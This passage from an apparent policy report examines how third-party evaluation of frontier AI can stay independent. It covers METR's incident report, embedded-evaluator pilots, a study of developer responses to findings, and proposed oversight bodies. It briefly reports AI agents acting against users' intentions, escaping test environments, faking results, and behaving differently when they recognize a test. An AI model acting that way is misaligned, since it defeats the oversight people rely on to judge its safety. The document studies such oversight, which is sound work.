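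The agreement let METR describe the inquiry's general scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. METR could quote only 30 passages from the agents' chains of thought, while its private report to OpenAI had included more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from omissions identified in the public report.

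OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies. Its worry that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future affected some of its editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that takes no fee can still face something like the rehiring incentive in Gujarat, because it needs the company to give it access again.

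METR published four weeks after signing the agreement. The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis took 39 months, but the institute's analysts had more complete records, and an independent panel set the scope of their work. METR wants outside experts investigating serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

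### The September pledges

The break-in strengthened the case for bringing evaluators in earlier. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone else uses it, and the company's monitoring and procedures affect the risk as much as the model does. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

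In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee level" access on September 12. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is looser because a company could keep it without giving anyone an employee's access.

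On September 18 Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about their release and talk to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

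Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture has the staff to expand quickly and does not depend on Anthropic for its survival. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that a leading model was unsafe could hurt that business.

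On the same day, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
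- **Different viewpoints.** Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and they can report where they disagree with one another or with employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time, to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
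- **Protection from retaliation.** A company cannot punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions through lawsuits, and their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators get what the company's own senior risk assessors get, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Several signatories run evaluation organizations and would gain if companies had to use them. But most of the conditions would also bind the evaluators, and some would cost them business. Accenture's arrangement could satisfy the ban on payment for favorable findings, but a contract that Anthropic funds and can end does not obviously meet the condition on secure funding.

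### What the evaluators may publish

On November 16 OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will first look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. It could find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and it would not have to wait for a finished product.

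The pilots still fall short of Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from the promise. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, and did not mention Altman's promise.

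Much of the argument is about publication. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", a much broader category than the letter would allow. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so under these terms METR could not have published some of the most important findings in its August report.

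OpenAI's board would still learn of them, because the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board oversees the company. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee. This meets one of the letter's demands. The arrangement helps if the committee is willing to overrule the company's managers, but customers and regulators would have to trust it to do so.

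Apollo may use what OpenAI employees tell it in its reports only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and Apollo finds no record of this. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim and how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims, but it also gives the company control over evidence that only its employees can provide.

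Apollo won the right to explain its working conditions, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can describe how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. These rights let readers see that evidence is missing, which makes it harder for a company to pass off a limited test as a thorough one, but they don't supply that evidence. At the Health Effects Institute, by contrast, sponsors have no vote on publication.

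Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An embedded evaluator would hold much more valuable secrets, so developers can reasonably insist on secure premises and some redactions. OpenAI can also reasonably screen Transluce employees for security risks and conflicts of interest, but security gives it less reason to have any further say over which employees take part.

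Goodfire's pilot looks more like a service to OpenAI than an outside check. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Even without a sale, an evaluator that a developer might want to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

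### Whether companies act on the findings

Better access would achieve little if companies ignored what evaluators found. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

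The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate public response that the company explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

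The study found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. It also found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86 percent figure may overstate how often companies ignored serious warnings, because a developer that fixed a problem without crediting the evaluator would count as not having responded. If evaluators warned a company privately and it fixed the fault before they published, the finding might not be in the sample. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models, which could be true even if the study found little public evidence of it.

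The study does show that even when a company says it takes evaluations seriously, outsiders can seldom connect a particular warning to a particular change. Casper had signed the open letter two months earlier, so he was not neutral about the need for stronger oversight, but the count rests on public documents that others can examine. The study recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes, as regulators require in industries such as drugs and aviation.

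### The charge of a shared outlook

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies they test. Critics also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. The critics fear that if most evaluators share that belief, they may look for catastrophic risks and interpret unclear results as signs of danger.

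METR has drawn particular attention for its ties to AI developers. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR, which now evaluates Anthropic. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judge its models.

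METR's reply addresses money and the timing of the appointment, but it doesn't address the assumptions evaluators may share without being paid to. Those assumptions matter less for findings that others could check, such as how many agents used a message board, than for deciding which dangers to test for or whether an odd result deserves a public warning. They might also make an evaluator harder on a company whose products it considers dangerous, so ties to effective altruism and ties to developers could bias the results in different directions.

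Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* puts more weight on incentives. Frightening discoveries about what a new model can do attract attention from journalists, company founders and social media users, which encourages evaluators to look for more such discoveries. Leicht suggests that evaluators become strictly commercial and less mission-driven, while governments and civil society groups decide what to test. This would separate those who run the tests from those who argue for them. But a commercial evaluator would need its next contract, and unless someone other than the developer chose and paid it, the problem that the Gujarat scheme tried to solve would return.

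Kalkar and colleagues also think that lawmakers, not evaluators, should decide which risks deserve regulation, and that evaluators should pay more attention to everyday harms from AI products. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would have a strong incentive to find faults, but they would also want to learn trade secrets, and some people doubt that such fierce competitors would agree to the reviews.

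Support for independent evaluation is broader than the critics suggest. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could escape human control, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist skeptical of many such predictions, and Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing bias in facial recognition. The groups that have gained access to models so far are less varied, and several come from the AI safety community. Developers choose whom to invite, so they could do more than METR to broaden the group by admitting evaluators with other priorities and letting them publish their disagreements.

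## Bodies proposed to oversee frontier AI evaluation

A frontier developer can choose its evaluators, negotiate their terms and often redact their reports. Several proposals from 2026 would give some of these powers to an industry association, an intelligence agency, a federal clearinghouse or a compulsory fund. Nearly all of their supporters promise independent testing, but the proposals differ in who pays, who appoints the leaders, who picks the evaluator, who publishes the findings and what happens after a bad result.

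### A self-regulator without a government overseer

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

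The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also turn promises that developers have already made into specific practices. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan, the companies' working group was still discussing in September whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted it had enough resources.

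The group was also considering leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former White House officials from both parties. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the field well, but if Barnes took the role while running METR, the authority would be certifying auditors on the advice of someone who runs one.

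As described so far, the Standards Authority is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA can also expel a firm, which usually puts it out of business. The Standards Authority would have no government overseer, and the companies had not set out its enforcement powers by late September (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Unless that changes, a developer that dislikes a standard could ignore it or leave.

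The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private one, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Self-regulation can start without Congress, and if all the leading developers follow the same standard, none gains by skipping tests.

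Critics doubt that the authority would be enough. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation alone will not work for AI. Some people in the industry also fear that the authority will keep competitors out, especially developers who release their models openly. The authority would decide how capable a model must be before its standards apply. Meta and many open-model developers would probably escape the first round of evaluations, but they could later fall under rules written by three of their rivals. CHAI faced a similar complaint from medical start-ups. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group with the same three companies among its founders, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new institutions that don't solve the problem.

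The White House accord covers more companies but commits them to little. President Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised to adopt internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Each company can also choose its own auditor.

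### Classified testing under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, Trump set up a federal testing scheme through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It covers only a model's ability to help attack or defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

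A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These are early users, such as operators of power grids or hospitals, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. They do not evaluate the model. The developer and the government choose them together.

Taxpayers pay for the testing, but the order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this leaves it unclear how some of the new work will be funded. It also warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and has no duty to publish them. The order also rules out compulsory licenses, so a developer whose model did badly in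 testing could still release it under this scheme.

An intelligence agency has advantages as a tester because it knows which hacking skills matter most. Keeping its tests secret also prevents developers from training models to pass them and avoids publishing details that could help attackers. But secrecy makes the results hard for anyone else to check. An article in Tech Policy Press contrasts the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government works from some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. Another Tech Policy Press article suggests a compromise in which officials could keep the tests classified but publish a simple threshold, such as the amount of computing power used, so that developers would know whether the government was likely to review their model.

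The government is also a customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Agencies that want to use a model soon may be less eager to find reasons for delay, and their interests may move closer to the developer's. Guston's account predicts that mutual policing will fail under this condition.

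The opposite problem appeared in 2026, when the administration cited national security in requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed that the technique in question was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that Anthropic also said the government had shown almost none of its evidence, and argues that the country has no neutral way to settle such a dispute. American carmakers and the EPA were in much the same position in the 1970s. The episode also makes the order's voluntary status less reassuring to developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but describes its secret benchmarks and review period as significant institutional architecture. A later administration could presumably make them compulsory.

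*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes two changes. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers work under long-term government agreements that restrict what they may do for anyone else. The agencies would still make the final decision. Second, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

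The research centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not need money from AI developers. But they do need government money, and a center that the Defense Department sponsors would be checking the judgment of the NSA, which is part of the same department. This arrangement could catch technical errors, though it offers less protection if officials want a particular answer.

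Civilian testers are further from the intelligence agencies but short of money. A person who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 wrote in Tech Policy Press that its evaluation team was excellent but small, and lacked the funding and access to work alongside developers. Some policy researchers have proposed an independent foundation to support NIST's AI work, according to Tech Policy Press. If the foundation took industry money, it would need to know about any earlier contact between NIST staff and the donors. The NIH's foundation lacked this information about NIH staff during the alcohol trial.

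### How the audit regulator's fee works

Several proposals for AI auditing draw on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects and disciplines the firms that audit American listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Enron's auditor had earned millions in consulting fees from the company whose accounts it was supposed to check.

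The board draws up a budget each year and the SEC approves it. The board then collects an "accounting support fee" from listed companies and, since a change in the law in 2010, from brokers and dealers. Each listed company pays in proportion to its size:

company's fee = total due from listed companies × (company's market value ÷ combined market value of all paying companies).

Suppose the board needs $300 million from companies worth $60 trillion in total. A company worth $600 billion accounts for 1 percent of that value, so it pays $3 million. If it refuses, it faces legal action, so it can't punish the board for a harsh inspection by withholding the money. The NFL could withhold money from NIH because the league had only pledged to pay.

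The fee funds only the PCAOB itself, and a listed company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for making an industry fund its own oversight, but not for having a third party assign evaluators. The evidence for third-party assignment comes from Gujarat and from Italy's towns.

The formula also works less well for a small industry. Thousands of companies share the PCAOB's costs, so its budget depends little on any one of them. If five equally large AI developers split the same $300 million, each would pay $60 million and have good reason to lobby Congress for a lower fee. Market value would also be a poor measure, because much of Google's value comes from advertising. Koivula and Tlaie would instead ask companies to contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that each of the largest companies would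 contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Unlike the PCAOB's fees, these contributions would be voluntary, so a company could stop paying if it disliked the work they funded.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit private AI auditors, collect fees from companies and decide which auditor examines which company. They compare the current arrangement to letting toy makers certify their own toys.

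Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight, partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent and more open to partisan influence as a result of two Supreme Court cases. In *Loper Bright*, the court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.

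That would keep political appointees away from the testing, but the clearinghouse would still decide who may test. An administration that wanted lenient audits, or audits that suited its view of AI, could accredit firms likely to produce them. The critics who accused METR of sharing the AI safety movement's outlook would probably care a great deal about who ran the accreditation.

The fees are also optional, which makes the system easier to start because Congress would not have to impose a new charge on a powerful industry. Auditors would get a steadier source of income, and a developer that joined could not choose the most lenient auditor. But the companies most worried about an audit have the least reason to join. CHAI's first certified laboratory had no models lined up to test when it opened, and its customers could keep their results private.

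### The compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their plan relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed or designated private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. They also want the system to cover hospitals, schools and employers that use AI, but it works in the same way for a frontier developer:

1. The law requires the developer to pay into a common fund in advance. The fee depends on how much work the evaluation is likely to take.
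2. An oversight body decides which IVOs are qualified for each kind of work. A separately governed fund administrator invites them to bid.
3. Each bidder submits a plan that names the model version, the question, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee considers competence first and compares prices only among qualified bidders. The developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't choose a different one.
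4. If the developer refuses a request for information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator may also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company can't pass by withholding records.
5. The developer can dispute the findings or fix the problem and have the model tested again. A second group of evaluators, paid from a protected reserve, reviews technical disputes.
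6. The administrator pays when the evaluator completes each stage of the approved plan. The result makes no difference to the fee.

Under the last rule, evaluators also earn nothing extra for finding more failures. This removes a direct financial reason to exaggerate a danger, though a frightening result can still bring attention. The administrator doesn't see the findings, which makes it harder to reward evaluators for particular conclusions. Evaluators may not sell advice to the companies they test, much as American law already bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

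The public would get less information than it does from the Health Effects Institute. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if corrective action were needed. Everyone else would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymized findings pooled from many evaluations. This would protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details. But outside scientists could not examine the reasoning behind a particular result, which they can do when the institute publishes a study with its critique.

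Kalkar and colleagues cite the institute as a precedent for supplementing industry money with limited public money and for keeping funders separate from reviewers. The institute's sponsors share a say over its board, but under the proposed fund, neither companies nor evaluators would have a role in governing the administrator. This guards against capture by industry, but it also gives developers less reason to accept an unwelcome result as fair.

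The plan requires many institutions that do not yet exist, including the oversight body, the administrator and the organizations that would certify individual evaluators and validate their methods. Setting them up could take years, while leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. Kalkar and colleagues accept this and suggest phasing in the requirements, probably starting with checks of an evaluator's expertise and record-keeping, which are possible now.

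Another option considered was to fund the oversight body through a trust. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta could not take that money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the board still depends on the company for later payments. A legal duty to pay would solve this problem more fully.

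Some of the industry supports the general idea. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a fathomai piece that also favors these organizations, reports that Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 calling for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says that insurers have no trusted outside evidence about catastrophic AI risks, so independent evaluation could help an insurance market develop. Insurers would then have their own reason to want accurate tests, because they would lose money on a model that an evaluator had wrongly called safe.

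### Laws that create demand for evaluators

States have acted first, but most of their laws create a supply of evaluators without requiring evaluations. Licensing evaluators has little effect if nobody has to hire one. This table draws on the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues.

| State law | Status | What it does | Who must be evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates qualified IVOs, which need the designation by 2028 | Nobody |
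| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot lets the state approve up to five IVOs | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires yearly independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | Nobody |
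| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would let the attorney general license IVOs | Nobody |

In Connecticut, a company that passes an evaluation may be able to use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. That could encourage companies to volunteer, but it also gives them more reason to look for an evaluator who will write a favorable report. The state chooses the five organizations, so it can limit this risk by choosing well.

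Illinois is the only one of these states to require frontier audits. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law does not name anyone to designate them. Their independence will be hard to judge if the developer pays them. Illinois developers could use California's list of designated organizations to find a qualified auditor, but they could still choose the most lenient one. Like the federal proposals, the Illinois law limits audits to catastrophic risks, leaving out the everyday harms that concern Kalkar and colleagues.

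Congress has considered stronger measures. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit frontier models twice a year for catastrophic risk. Nobody could sue these evaluators over their work except for willful misconduct. This would protect them from lawsuits by developers, as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter also demanded, but it would leave people harmed by a careless audit with little recourse. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. The FRONTIER AI Act, which followed in July, would require an assessment every six months by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses.

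Neither proposal had become law by October. Both will be difficult to pass, since Trump opposed federal legislation in September and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked.

A law that requires evaluations also has to specify how bad a result must be before the government intervenes. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary bans like the one Anthropic believes it suffered, but it could leave a regulator unable to act on a serious finding. Kalkar and colleagues also object that the draft lets a developer define what evaluators should look for.

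### Which designs are jointly governed

The table sets the main designs beside the Health Effects Institute, which an industry and its regulator both pay for and neither controls.

| Design | Type | Who pays | Who is in charge | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Joint governance | EPA and industry | A board whose new members both sponsors approve | An independent research committee |
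| Standards Authority | Self-regulation | Presumably its members | Leaders chosen by the founding companies | Undecided |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government testing | Taxpayers | The NSA and other agencies | Agencies run the tests |
| The order with outside assessors | Government testing | Taxpayers | The same agencies | The Defense Department |
| Federal clearinghouse | Licensing with assignment | Companies that opt in | A federal body | The clearinghouse |
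| Compulsory fund | Licensing with assignment | Companies, by law | An administrator independent of companies | The fund's committee |
| California SB 813 | Licensing | Whoever wants an evaluation | A state agency | The company, if it wants one |

None of the new designs is jointly governed in this strict sense. The clearinghouse comes fairly close because it combines industry money with government oversight, but the government alone would be in charge. The compulsory fund could accept some public money, but it would exclude the companies from its management. Its supporters would reply that companies required to pay and be tested do not need to agree on who runs the fund. This argument is reasonable for a regulator but weaker for a body whose scientific findings both sides are supposed to believe, particularly if a later government can replace its leaders.

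The public-private version of the Standards Authority might have been jointly governed, depending on how the White House divided the appointments and costs. It failed partly because the heads of two large companies saw no need for it. The carmakers of the 1970s had a stronger reason to cooperate, since they could not sell a new car model without the EPA's approval. Neither the state laws nor the executive order requires frontier developers to get such approval. A developer that needed federal approval to release a model would gain much more from evidence that the government was already prepared to trust.

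## What the bodies that kept trust had in common

Anyone choosing among the new designs for overseeing frontier AI needs to know which parts of the Health Effects Institute's arrangement protected it. The table compares the institute with the bodies that lost trust and with Gujarat's two audit schemes. The last row is the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI), which helps test whether joint funding matters because BP alone paid for it after its 2010 oil spill.

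| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | Who chooses the questions | Who chooses the investigators | Data | Who controls publication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and industry | Both sponsors approve board members | Research committee, after asking sponsors | Research committee, with board approval | Institute has full access | Institute, with a published critique | Both sponsors still pay after 46 years |
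| TERA | A client for each job | Founder has a permanent board seat | The client | TERA, including reviewers | Often industry's own studies | TERA lists values in its own database | Environmental groups and some academics distrust it |
| Football study | NFL pledge, then NIH | NIH | NIH | NIH, but the league could withhold money | Not at issue | Not at issue | League withdrew |
| Alcohol trial | Five companies and NIH | NIH | Officials and researchers, after talks with companies | Officials, who favored one team | Trial ended early | Trial ended early | NIH stopped it |
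| Gujarat, old scheme | Each plant | Regulator certifies auditors | The law | The plant | Auditor's readings | Report goes to the regulator | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat, new scheme | A central pool | Regulator certifies auditors | The law | A lottery | Auditor's readings, with independent checks | Report goes to the regulator | False reports of compliance fell about 80 percent |
| CHAI laboratories | The developer | Board mostly from founding partners | The developer | The developer | Hospital records that fit the developer's specification | The developer | Hardly any tests |
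| GoMRI | BP | BP and the Gulf states' alliance, half each | Research board, but both parties approve each call | Research board | Public database | The researchers | Completed its program |

### Testing the features one by one

The Health Effects Institute had two opposed sponsors paying for the same studies, which TERA never had. Equal funding explains little about why the institute kept trust. TERA took money from industry and government for decades, in nearly equal amounts in some years, and still lost the trust of environmental groups. The institute's sponsors now pay unequal shares of its core program, but the change is too recent to show whether this matters.

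A board of outsiders looks more useful. The institute keeps its board separate from its sponsors, whereas most of CHAI's voting directors worked for its founding partners and TERA's founder had a permanent seat. But outsiders can't object to what they don't know about, as the foundation that handled the alcohol companies' money found.

Whether sponsors chose the investigators comes closest to separating the successes from the failures. A committee chose them at the institute, and a lottery assigned them in Gujarat's new scheme. TERA's clients, CHAI's developers and the plants in Gujarat's old scheme all chose who would judge them. But NIH formally chose the scientists in both of its failures, so keeping sponsors out of the choice works only if they have already committed the money and have not helped shape the project.

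Both the institute and Gujarat's new scheme also had someone else check the work. TERA, by contrast, chose the reviewers for its own staff's study. NIH's outside reviewers found serious flaws in the alcohol trial, but only in 2018, after it had begun enrolling people. A review of finished work would have come even later.

The evidence on publication is mixed. CHAI let developers keep bad results private, while the institute publishes everything. But Gujarat's auditors began reporting more honestly even though the public rarely saw their reports, because the regulator received every report, whatever the findings. The essential protection seems to be that the company being examined can't keep a bad result from people who can act on it, including the public when the research is meant to settle a public dispute.

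Legal pressure can bring companies in, but it doesn't make the results honest. It was present in both successes and failures. The Clean Air Act gave carmakers a reason to join the institute, but a court order also backed Gujarat's old audits, and DuPont was under a binding settlement when a panel set the lenient limit for C8. CHAI had no such pressure and attracted almost no customers.

Because there are so few cases and their features tend to occur together, this comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. For example, it gives reason to doubt that equal funding explains why these bodies kept trust, but it isn't enough to determine how much the institute's review committee adds once sponsors have no part in the selection.

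### The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded off Louisiana in April 2010, killing 11 people, and the well leaked for nearly three months. On May 24, BP pledged $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill. BP's chief scientist had asked Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation, to lead the program. She accepted only after assurances that she could choose her own team and run it like an independent agency, according to Chemistry World.

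Many people were skeptical. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued in *BP Is Poised to Obstruct or Buy Scientific Research in the Gulf* that a panel BP had picked offered no guarantee of independence. The group feared that BP would fund research on narrow questions, such as how many fish eggs died that spring, and avoid studying the long-term effects on bluefin tuna. It wanted BP to give the money to a body like the National Academy of Sciences.

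Mascarelli's *White House stalls oil-slick research* reports that the White House threw the plans into turmoil in June by telling BP to consult the region's governors. The governors wanted the money to go to universities in their own states. Jörg Imberger, one of the six scientists on BP's panel, called their involvement "rather unfortunate", Inside Higher Ed reported. The program therefore faced possible interference from both BP, which might want mild findings, and the governors, who wanted the grants.

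BP and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a nonprofit whose members are the governors of the five Gulf states, signed a contract in March 2011. Under the amended version (GoMRI, 2015), each side appoints ten members of a 20-person research board. Members must have recognized research credentials and can't be BP employees or political appointees. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of them, or 14 votes, so neither side's ten appointees can approve anything alone. But BP and the alliance can each dismiss their own appointees at any time without giving a reason, which could make members reluctant to support a study that is awkward for the side that appointed them.

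BP kept some influence over the research questions. The board could not change the program's five research themes without BP's agreement, and BP and the alliance both had to approve each call for proposals. After that, the board chose the projects without consulting either of them. Research teams had to certify that BP had not suggested or shaped their work. They could publish without BP's approval, apart from any exceptions in the contract's intellectual property policy. They had to submit their data to a public repository within a year of collecting them, or when they published.

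By the end, the program had awarded more than $410 million for research and produced over 1,500 peer-reviewed papers, according to its own history, *From Disaster to Understanding* (2021). In *Introduction to the special issue* (2016), an overview from inside the program, Shepherd, Benoit and colleagues report that only 4 to 8 percent of proposals succeeded and estimate that public health received about 5 percent of the research money. BP had separately funded studies of cleanup workers' health before the board existed, so this small share may not support NRDC's fear about the choice of questions.

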